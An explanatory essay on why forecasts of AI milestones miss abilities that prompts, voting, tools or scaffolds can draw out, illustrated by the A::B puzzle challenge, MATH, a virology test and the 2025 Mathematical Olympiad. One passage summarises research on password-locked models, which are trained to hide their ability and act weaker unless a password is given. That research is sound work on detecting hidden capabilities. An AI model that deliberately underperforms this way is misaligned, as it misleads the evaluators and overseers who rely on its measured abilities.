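# Why forecasters miss AI capabilities that only need the right elicitation

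## What elicitation is and how an ability can exist unseen

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually predict the year in which a model will first reach a milestone, such as passing a given exam or proving a given theorem. Forecasters tend to start from the best result on record. For large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, that result depends on both how a developer trained the model and how somebody used it. Elicitation means getting an already trained model to show an ability. If nobody has done this well, the best result on record understates what the model can do, and a forecaster who relies on it may predict too late a date for the milestone.

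### The A::B challenge

A puzzle from April 2024 shows the effect on a small scale. The programmer Victor Taelin, in *GPTs dumb*, defined a toy system called A::B. It has four symbols, which he called tokens: `A#`, `#A`, `B#` and `#B`. Whenever two neighbours have their hash signs facing each other, the solver must act on the pair. Four such pairs are possible, so there are four rules:

- `A#` followed by `#A`: delete both
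- `B#` followed by `#B`: delete both
- `A#` followed by `#B`: swap the two, so that `#B` comes first
- `B#` followed by `#A`: swap the two, so that `#A` comes first

The solver carries on until no hash signs face each other. Taelin's original post carried a seven-token instance, which takes seven rewrites by hand:

```
A# B# B# #A B# #A #B    start
A# B# #A B# B# #A #B    third and fourth tokens swap
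A# #A B# B# B# #A #B    second and third swap
B# B# B# #A #B          A# #A disappears
B# B# #A B# #B          third and fourth swap
B# B# #A                B# #B disappears
B# #A B#                second and third swap
#A B# B#                first and second swap; finished
```

Taelin's post, quoted on the page of the prediction market *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, began "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve". "GPT" here means any model built on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Taelin wrote that most children could learn the puzzle and solve it in a minute, but that every existing AI failed.

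After people pushed back, Taelin offered $10,000 in *A::B Prompting Challenge* for a prompt that solved at least 90% of random 12-token instances, or 45 out of 50. Contestants could use any GPT model that was already public. The prompt could be up to 8,000 tokens long (here meaning the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and the model had 32,000 more for its working and answer. Taelin ruled out training on the problem, internet access and running code.

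*Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, a newsletter issue, reports that the best models started at about 10% and that contestants passed 90% within 48 hours. Taelin declared the challenge beaten. The contestants had changed only the prompts, without training any models. In a side contest for the cheapest working prompt, one entrant reported 11 correct out of 12 with gpt-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 then about a year old.

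The choice of model still mattered. The winner of the side contest had tried for some time to make Claude 3 Sonnet work, but the model made too many mistakes. Another entry got 8 out of 12, and it missed three of the other four because it hit a 4,096-token output limit before finishing the answer.

The case is weaker evidence about forecasting than it first looks. Taelin changed the target. He explained that the seven-token instance in his post was only an example, and he conceded that his original statement was "absolutely wrong" because GPTs could obviously solve instances of that length. He set the new target at 12 tokens partly so that a win would be possible, and he did not claim to be sure that nobody would succeed. He still held a version of his original view, that no GPT would ever handle 20-token instances without running code.

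The win at 12 tokens doesn't refute that. A 12-token instance needs at most 36 rewrites, while a 20-token instance can need up to 100. A model that got each rewrite right 99.7% of the time and never caught its own errors would solve a 36-step instance about 90% of the time and a 100-step instance about 74% of the time. So the challenge disproved a confident claim about what public models could do with a good prompt, but it didn't establish how long an instance they could solve.

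### The basic terms

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs elicitation experiments to find out how dangerous a model could be if skilled people used it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: better prompts, tools such as a command line, picking the best of several answers, and scaffolds. A scaffold is the program around a model that sends it prompts, runs its tools and controls what happens next. For forecasting, light further training also counts as elicitation.

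A latent ability is one that a fixed model would show under some feasible elicitation but has not yet shown. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under a given setup and its score under the best feasible setup. If the newsletter's two A::B figures belong to the same model, the gap at the start was at least 80 percentage points, and it could have been larger because a better prompt than the winning one may exist.

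"Feasible" needs a limit, since a prompt can contain the answer. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model possesses a capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example, translating single French words into English, the prompt may tell the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. The distinction matters for A::B because it has only about 16,000 seven-token instances, few enough, as Taelin pointed out, that somebody could fit every solution into a prompt. There are nearly 17 million 12-token instances, and no lookup table of that size fits in 8,000 tokens, so the model had to do the rewriting, even if the prompt spelled out how.

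### How a fixed model comes to show more

Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to give the final A::B string immediately, it must do all the rewrites within that limit. Writing out every line, as in the worked example above, reduces each step to a single swap or deletion, and the text records the current state.

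A more recent case, described in *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, involves an Ancient Greek textbook exercise that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to solve. The person who had posed it as a challenge tried the newer Opus 4.7, which also failed, but the option that lets the model reason before answering had been off by mistake. With it on, Opus 4.7 solved the exercise in one attempt.

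Tools let a model hand off part of a task. One A::B contestant thought ChatGPT had solved the instances, until another pointed out that it had probably written and run a program. Taelin had banned this because it makes the puzzle trivial. A model that loses track after thirty swaps can still write a short program that makes every swap correctly.

Majority voting means sampling many answers from a model and submitting the most common one. Suppose a model gets the right answer 40% of the time and its errors are spread over dozens of wrong answers. Any single attempt will probably fail, but the most common answer in a hundred attempts will almost certainly be right. If instead one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, voting is less accurate than a single attempt.

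Scaffolds can combine all of this. In 2026 OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for about fifty years, and released the prompt. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the company told the model to spread the work over up to 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Without a run of the same model that lacked those instructions, it is hard to say how much they contributed.

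Light fine-tuning, meaning a little extra training on a small set of examples, does change the model, so it sits at the edge of what counts as elicitation. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a way to see where the edge is. Take two possible responses, *a* and *b*. Let p₀ be a response's probability before training and q its probability afterwards, let R be the reward that training gives it, and let β measure how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. Then, at the optimum:

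log [q(a) / q(b)] = log [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

Suppose a model starts out giving the right answer 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 90% of the time, the reward difference between them is 1, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by e⁵, or about 148, which raises them from 1 to 90 to roughly 1.6 to 1. On a benchmark this would look like a new skill. But training of this kind amplifies what the model already sometimes does, so if the right answer had started at one in a trillion, it would still almost never appear.

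Greenblatt and colleagues tested the idea on models whose abilities they had hidden themselves. They trained each model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the lost performance without the password. On tasks with long written answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this took a few hundred demonstrations. The results are encouraging for finding latent abilities with little effort, though an ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier to recover than one that nobody has ever drawn out.

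### Five situations behind "no AI has done this"

A forecaster learns less than it seems from reading that no AI has done a task. That claim can be true in at least five situations, which imply very different dates for when an AI will first do the task.

A model may have an ability that goes unseen because nobody has tested for it properly and more than once. Something close to this happened in 2026 with an open problem in a benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The mathematician Will Brian and a co-author had failed to prove one of their own conjectures from 2019. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the group then ran the problem in its own scaffold, where GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could all solve it at least some of the time, so the ability was not limited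 to one model or one lucky conversation.

An ability can also go unseen when people have run the test but nobody has found the method that elicits it, as happened with A::B in its first days. How long it stays unseen depends on how many people are looking and how unusual the method is. A prize helps by getting more people to look.

A laboratory may also have a result it has not published. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten mathematical problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had used an internal version of a model it had not yet released. Until the announcement, an outsider going by the public record would have counted all ten problems as unsolved. Willison also noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without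 finding a solution.

Forecasters usually assume one of the remaining two situations. In the first, the model needs further training to gain an ability that no prompt, tool or light fine-tuning would bring out. In the second, the ability is out of reach of both the model and any modest extension of it. Li and Liu describe a similar range: a model produces some behaviours routinely, some only rarely across many samples, some only after a chain of unlikely steps, and some effectively never. But if search or tool use brings a new behaviour within reach, they call that creating a capability, whereas a forecaster should count it as elicitation whenever the forecasting question permits those methods, because it doesn't require a new model.

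The situations can be hard to tell apart even when you have the model, as the Ancient Greek exercise shows. Greek accents shift with the neighbouring words, and Opus 4.6 corrected some of them and missed others. It seemed to know the rules, because it got every accent right when given an English translation of the passage to turn back into Greek. The challenge was to get a correct answer out of it without knowing any Greek. There were just over 20 submissions, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Most had the model check its work or choose among many attempts, and on average they seem to have done worse than the plain exercise with reasoning switched on. According to a comment on *my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who led the password work, also failed after spending about $100 on a scaffold. Opus 4.6 had the knowledge, but a new model, Opus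 4.7, settled the matter when it came out little more than a week after the challenge began.

### What a failed attempt shows

When a model fails a task, the result shows only that it failed with a particular prompt, set of tools and scoring method. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because a hard-to-find prompt might still do better.

Small details of a test can produce a failure on their own. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first found that fine-tuning had lowered its models' commonsense performance by 3 percentage points, with a loss in all 12 versions trained. When the models answered the same 300 questions with a single letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and the paper withdrew the finding. But on logic questions, the letter-only format lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected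 from guessing.

A failure can also mean that the model lacks the ability. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that standard prompts masked the ability of large models on 7.7% of benchmark problems. That is enough to make a forecast about a particular task wrong, but far too little to explain most wrong answers. Twenty failed attempts are real evidence that the ability is absent if they use different approaches, but if they are all variations on "check your work", they are closer to one attempt repeated. Later sections cover how to test for a latent ability.

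### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question needs an event, a deadline and resolution rules, which are the written conditions for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. The forecaster answers with a probability. For example, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives a 4% chance that an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, would be able to solve that contest's hardest problem. The rules define "hardest" as usually problem 6, but problem 3 under certain combinations of topics. This detail matters because a forecaster can be right about the technology and still lose on the wording. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares in "yes" and "no", and the price serves as the group's probability. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so about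 one in 25 of the events they give a 4% chance should happen. One such event happening is little evidence against a forecaster, but if a fifth of them happen, the forecaster is leaving something out.

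## The 2021 forecasts for the MATH test and what they missed

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best score by then was 50.3%.

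Most of the forecasters' error did not come from missing latent ability, even though the winning system used two methods that don't require a new model. It wrote out its reasoning and voted over many answers.

### The contest

Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each score, so we can check their stated uncertainty as well as their central guess. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four years, with more of the money on the later years. With 60 to 70 participants, that averages about $20 per person for each yearly question.

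| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

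The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. If the four questions were independent and each interval really had a 90% chance of containing the result, two or more misses would happen about 5% of the time. Progress on the altered images was slower than forecast.

The forecasters missed on MMLU because they underestimated how much the models would improve, and elicitation had little to do with it. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) lists scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 60.0% for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 and 67.5% for DeepMind's Chinchilla in March 2022. All three models answered after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt.

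MATH was a stranger case because almost nobody expected a high score soon. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions for *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), and graded only the final answer. They also gave six university students 20 of the problems each. One who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

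The 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, scored 5.2% when its prompt included a few solved examples. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend in model size and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. They concluded that the field needed new algorithms. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

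The Hypermind crowd was more optimistic than Steinhardt. Its central forecasts were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, and the 2025 forecast surprised him. The crowd expected a model to solve about half the problems in 2025, but one did so in 2022.

### Dividing the gain

The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a Google system that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They further trained PaLM, Google's general language model, on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics, keeping the formulas that earlier collections of web text had often stripped out. Their prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, so the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. For the top score they used majority voting, taking the most common of 64 answers from the largest version,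 which has 540 billion parameters.

Their results allow a simple subtraction:

| Stage | MATH score | Gain (points) | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best published score in 2021 | 6.9% | | |
| PaLM 540B with the worked-solution prompt | 8.8% | 1.9 | 4% |
| Minerva 540B, one answer per problem | 33.6% | 24.8 | 57% |
| Minerva 540B, majority vote over 64 answers | 50.3% | 16.7 | 38% |

Further training on mathematical text supplied more than half of the total gain of 43.4 points. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) wrongly attributes Minerva's gains largely to chain-of-thought prompting and sampling.

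The table has no separate row for written-out reasoning because both PaLM and Minerva used the worked-solution prompt. Its effect could be part of the first gain, the second or both. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues found that models did worse on MATH when they wrote out a solution first. But on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* puts PaLM's benefit from chain of thought at about 40 points. Minerva might have scored far below 33.6% if it had had to answer immediately, in which case the prompt also produced some of the 24.8-point gain.

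The first gain came partly from a change in grading, as well as from the larger model and the new prompt. Lewkowycz and colleagues used software to recognise equivalent answers, such as 1/√3 and √3/3, which added about a point to the Minerva scores they checked.

Minerva's developers also looked for signs that the model had memorised the test. They took twenty problems that the 62-billion-parameter version had solved, changed the wording or the numbers, and found that the model was not clearly more accurate on the originals. In a separate check of that model's answers, about 8% of those with the right final answer had faulty or incomplete reasoning, which is too few to explain a gain of this size.

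The 24.8 points count as elicitation only if the training behind them was "light", and the largest Minerva trained on 26 billion tokens over 29 days, which is hard to call light. A side experiment tried lighter training on the smallest model, PaLM 8B. Fine-tuning it on MATH's own practice problems raised its score from 1.5% to 5.6% at best, while the full mathematical training raised it to 14.1%. The 5.6% is, if anything, too high, since the researchers chose the stopping point by looking at the test score. A better method of light fine-tuning might have recovered more, but this evidence suggests that the long training mostly gave the model abilities it didn't have before.

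### Why the shares depend on the order

The percentages in the table look more exact than they are. Each one measures what a step added after the steps above it, and a different order gives different shares. The scores of the smallest and largest models show how much this matters:

| | 8 billion parameters | 540 billion parameters | Gain from size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 8.8% | 7.3 |
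| Minerva, one answer | 14.1% | 33.6% | 19.5 |
| Minerva, majority vote | 25.4% | 50.3% | 24.9 |

Going from PaLM 8B to Minerva 540B with one answer adds 32.1 points. If the larger model comes first, size gets 7.3 of them and mathematical training gets 24.8. If the training comes first, it gets only 12.6 and size gets 19.5. So the share credited to size is either 23% or 61%, from the same four scores. Averaging the two orders gives 13.4 points to size and 18.7 to training, which is a reasonable convention but no more than that. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean either, because the 8-billion-parameter model trained on about six times as many tokens as the largest one.)

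Voting also adds little when a model's most common answer is usually wrong. *LLaMA* (2023), which introduced a family of models from Meta, gives the nearest comparison. Its 65-billion-parameter model had no special mathematical training and scored 10.6%, close to PaLM 540B. Voting raised that to 20.5%, a gain of 9.9 points, compared with 16.7 for Minerva.

If voting had added 9.9 points to PaLM, the score would have been 18.7% before any mathematical training, and the training would have added the remaining 31.6 points. Voting's share of the whole gain would then drop from 38% to 23%. I'd treat 23% to 38% as a rough range for voting alone, and written-out reasoning would add an unknown amount to that.

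### What the public models of 2021 could have done

The forecasting contest closed to new entries at the end of September 2021, before Minerva or its training data existed. The web pages used to train Minerva date from January 2022, and Google published PaLM, the model it was built on, in April 2022. No prompt could therefore have produced Minerva's 50.3% score when the contest closed. It is fairer to ask what GPT-3 and its contemporaries could have scored with methods that people found later.

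Prompting and voting would probably not have raised GPT-3's MATH score above the 12.7% that the forecasters gave. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter model is a usable stand-in for GPT-3, which it beats on most of the benchmarks in *LLaMA*. Voting over 256 answers raised its MATH score from 3.9% to 8.8%. The same proportional improvement would have taken GPT-3 from 5.2% to about 12%. This is a crude estimate, since the two models had different prompts and training data. But based on it, someone who had foreseen majority voting and applied it to GPT-3, the best-known public model of the day, would have had no reason to raise the forecast.

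More gains came from further training. PaLM 8B was worse at MATH than GPT-3, yet two weeks of mathematical training plus voting brought it to 25.4%, twice the forecast. *Llemma* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) later applied a similar recipe to openly available models and beat Google's Minerva at equal size. A well-funded laboratory could plausibly have done something like this in 2021. The original MATH paper even contained a hint that it would work, since a tiny model trained on mathematics exercises matched a version of GPT-3 130 times its size. These gains needed no larger model, but they don't count as latent ability, because somebody had to collect the data and do the training.

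General models from outside Google were also improving. Lewkowycz and colleagues ran davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, on the same test. With one answer per problem, it scored 19.1%, already above the forecast, although it is unclear how much mathematics OpenAI had included in its training data.

The best case for a latent ability in 2021 involves tools. That November, *Solving Linear Algebra by Program Synthesis* (Drori and Verma, 2021) reported perfect accuracy on questions from two university linear algebra courses. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, wrote programs that computed the answers. Drori and Verma reworded questions interactively until the programs worked, so a good deal of human skill went into the result.

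Drori, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems*, then tried the approach on MATH itself. Codex solved 72.2% of a sample of 90 problems without examples, and 81.1% once the researchers added similar solved problems to the prompt. These numbers need a large discount:

- The sample left out geometry and any problem with an image, and 90 problems leave a margin of error of about nine points either way on the 72.2%.
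- The researchers added examples only when the program had produced a wrong answer, which they could know only by checking the answer key.
- The scores come from code-davinci-002, a later version of Codex than the one available when the forecasts opened.

Even after that discount, a 2021 model with a Python interpreter might well have beaten 12.7%, but it's unclear whether the score would have counted. The rules allowed "scratch space" and didn't mention calculators or code. In the comments on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), one person argued that the questions assumed no calculator, as in the human competitions. Another could find nothing ruling one out in the text of the equivalent question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The forecasters may have missed a lot of latent ability if code was allowed, but there was little to miss if it wasn't.

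### Other explanations for the miss

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be, so some forecasters could not express their full uncertainty. This may have mattered for MMLU, but it matters much less for MATH. Eli Lifland, a participant who disliked the limit, had not reached it on the MATH question. He thought that even with a more flexible interface, he would very likely have given a result this high less than a 5% chance.

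Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast made without any such limit. Its forecast for 2026 gave roughly a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%, which neither the interface nor the small prizes can explain.

A lack of earlier results is a much better explanation. The forecasters had only seven scores, all between 3.0% and 6.9%, from two families of models in a single paper. These showed that MATH was hard for those models, but were little help in predicting how fast scores would rise once more people tried. Scores on other language benchmarks had jumped early. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew this history could have given a high score a decent chance without knowing which method would produce it.

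Showing forecasters the current score may have made their predictions less accurate. One participant, commenting on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, recalled that Hypermind plotted the score on the question page and suspected that this pulled less informed forecasters' predictions down towards it.

Google released the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed, apparently by coincidence. If Google had released it a day later, the best score at closing would have been PaLM's 8.8%, or 6.9% without PaLM. The forecast of 12.7% would then have been slightly too high, not a famous underestimate. The first-year result is therefore a poor measure of how wrong the forecasters were about the pace of progress.

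The later years are better evidence, and scores in those years also exceeded the forecasts. By June 2023 the best eligible score was 69.6%, while the Hypermind crowd had predicted 21% in 2021. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked on Metaculus what the record would be at the start of 2025. It was 94.8%, and the Hypermind crowd had predicted 52% for six months later.

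## What other resolved forecasts show

MATH is only one test, and forecasters may have been unlucky with it. Many more AI forecasts have resolved since, and some were nearly exact or too high. To see what went wrong in each case, it helps to check whether any model that existed when the forecasters answered could already have met the milestone.

If a model that existed at the time of the forecast could already reach the milestone, then nobody had tested the ability, nobody had found the method, or a laboratory had an unpublished result. If no existing model could, the milestone needed new training or was further out of reach. Which case applies depends on the date of the forecast, because a milestone that needed new training in 2022 may have needed only a better method by 2025.

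### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, such as what went wrong in an experiment. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, built it from questions written by 68 virologists and removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) when an AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most participants expected it after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

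TIME dates the survey to between December 2024 and February 2025, so the forecasters were wrong within months. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was running but didn't release it until April. The scores in SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* show how the models that people could already use compared with human experts:

| | Score | Share of virologists beaten | Public during the survey? |
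|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, on questions in their own field | 22.1% (average) | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | not given | more than half | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% | No |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% | No |

A public model had therefore been better than the typical virologist for about ten months before the survey began. This ability seems to have gone untested rather than to have needed an unusual method. SecureBio attributes the scores to the models' training text, which contains the combined knowledge of many specialists, and doesn't credit a clever prompt or scaffold. Virologists were also unlikely to notice the ability by accident. When SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether they used language models in their work, all said no.

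The forecasting question required a model to match the best of five teams, though, which is harder than beating a typical virologist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat three-quarters of individual virologists, but that doesn't establish that it would have matched the best team. Doing so may have needed o3, which OpenAI had already built. Most likely, public models had an untested ability that brought them close to the required score, and an unreleased model reached it.

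Forecasters may also have overestimated the virologists. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers measured the top team only after collecting the forecasts, so nobody taking the survey knew what score an AI needed. SecureBio had also expected the individual experts to do better. A forecaster who assumed a team would score 70% could have been right about AI and still given a date years too late. But a forecaster who knew that Claude had scored 33.6% and the experts 22.1% would have had little reason to predict a date as late as 2030.

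### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people about threats to humanity, along with shorter-term questions that could test their accuracy. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the questions that have resolved concerned AI abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two main groups had put on what actually happened:

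| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The MATH row is hard to explain by missing methods. The Minerva result came out early in the tournament, so anyone could read about the methods behind that score for most of the tournament. The forecasters still gave the later result a low probability. They could not see the next few generations of models. Better elicitation surely produced some of the later gains, but new training is more likely the main cause on all three benchmarks.

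These forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters also did worse than a rule that just extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which favored the rule, so the result isn't specific to AI. It still suggests checking the trend before looking for a hidden ability.

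### The Mathematical Olympiad, with and without an unreleased model

In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard, each scoring 35 out of 42. Both solved problems 1 to 5 and missed problem 6, as Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Only Google had officially entered, and the organisers certified its result, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

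Neither model was public. Google used a custom research version of Gemini. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, described an experimental model that worked without tools or internet access in two 4.5-hour sessions.

The same month, two researchers got the same five problems out of a model that anyone could use. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a scaffold around Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the contest. They turned off web search, code and all other tools. The scaffold works as follows:

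1. The model writes a full proof. The prompt tells it to put rigour first and to report a partial result if it can't finish.
2. The model reviews and improves its own draft. Gemini could spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning per query and nearly always used them up on the first draft, so this step gives it a second allowance.
3. A new prompt tells the same model to act as a grader. It must list every error and gap in the proof without repairing any.
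4. The model revises the proof using that list, and the grader checks it again. An optional extra step removes complaints that turn out to be mistaken.
5. The scaffold accepts a proof that passes five checks and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults. The researchers ran the whole procedure repeatedly until a proof got through.

Without the scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% in tests by MathArena, which evaluates models on new competitions. That score already included some elicitation, because the model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked the one it judged best. With the scaffold, it solved five of the six problems, or 83.3% (Huang and Yang give 85.7%), which is about 52 percentage points higher.

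In the first version of the work, two of the five solutions depended on hints. Huang and Yang told the model to use induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. Choosing the right approach is part of solving an Olympiad problem, so a strict judge could have rejected both solutions. Huang and Yang later removed the hints, changed nothing else, and got correct proofs of both problems using more computation. The hints had therefore saved computation, not supplied a missing ability.

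The scaffold also worked on problems it wasn't developed around. MathArena ran the published code on a university mathematics competition held after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the scaffold, which would have placed it 3rd among the 434 human contestants, and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it 92nd.

A forecaster who thought in early July 2025 that no public model could win gold was therefore wrong because they lacked a method for eliciting that performance. Huang and Yang had been using part of the method, their grading prompt, since well before the contest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) similarly interprets the laboratories' golds as realising potential that earlier models already had. In May, Google had reported that its Deep Think system solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad.

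Elicitation doesn't help explain the errors in the 2022 forecasts. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't exist then, and no scaffold would have enabled the models that did exist to win an Olympiad gold. Those forecasters underestimated how much three years of new training would improve models.

The forecasters were also unlucky that the 2025 exam had unusually few hard problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates Olympiad problems on a difficulty scale where 25 is medium and 50 is "brutal". Five of the 2025 problems were rated 25 or below, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. In 2024, Google's earlier system solved a problem rated 40, harder than any the 2025 systems solved, but still got only silver. With a more typical set of problems, the first gold might have come a year later.

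This scaffold stopped helping at Problem 6, which Chen rated 50. Huang and Yang used the scaffold on it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, and all three failed.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The tournament's forecasters had to look up to three years ahead. A one-year survey is a better test of whether people misjudge the models they already have. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, collected answers from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 for AI Digest, a site that explains developments in AI. The respondents were unusually bullish, and half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

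| Benchmark | Task | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |

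Only the Cybench result came in far above the forecasts. Most of these results would have done so if forecasters routinely overlooked large latent abilities. Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, and about 81% of those contained the result across the five benchmarks. Five outcomes are too few to establish that the group was well calibrated, but they show no sign of a general bias towards pessimism.

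The FrontierMath forecast of 40% was less accurate than it looks, because it combined forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3's score of 24% partway through the survey. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10 points too high. The early forecasters had missed an unpublished laboratory result that, before the end of 2024, already exceeded their median forecast for the end of 2025.

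The RE-Bench forecast deserves more credit, although 1.13 may understate what AI could do. That score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which weren't tested, might have scored higher. The starting score already reflected a lot of elicitation, because one of the two leading models was scored on the best of 128 attempts at each task. This may have left smaller gains from elicitation for forecasters to miss.

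The survey's organisers told respondents that the record on Cybench was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. If respondents had added the missing ten points to their forecasts, the median would have been 72% and the error would have halved.

Epoch AI read respondents' reasons and found two likely causes for the rest. Many had not extended the existing trend, and many expected laboratories to avoid publicising high hacking scores. New models probably account for most of the actual rise. On OpenAI's own set of professional hacking problems, o1 scored 23% and o3 scored 58%.

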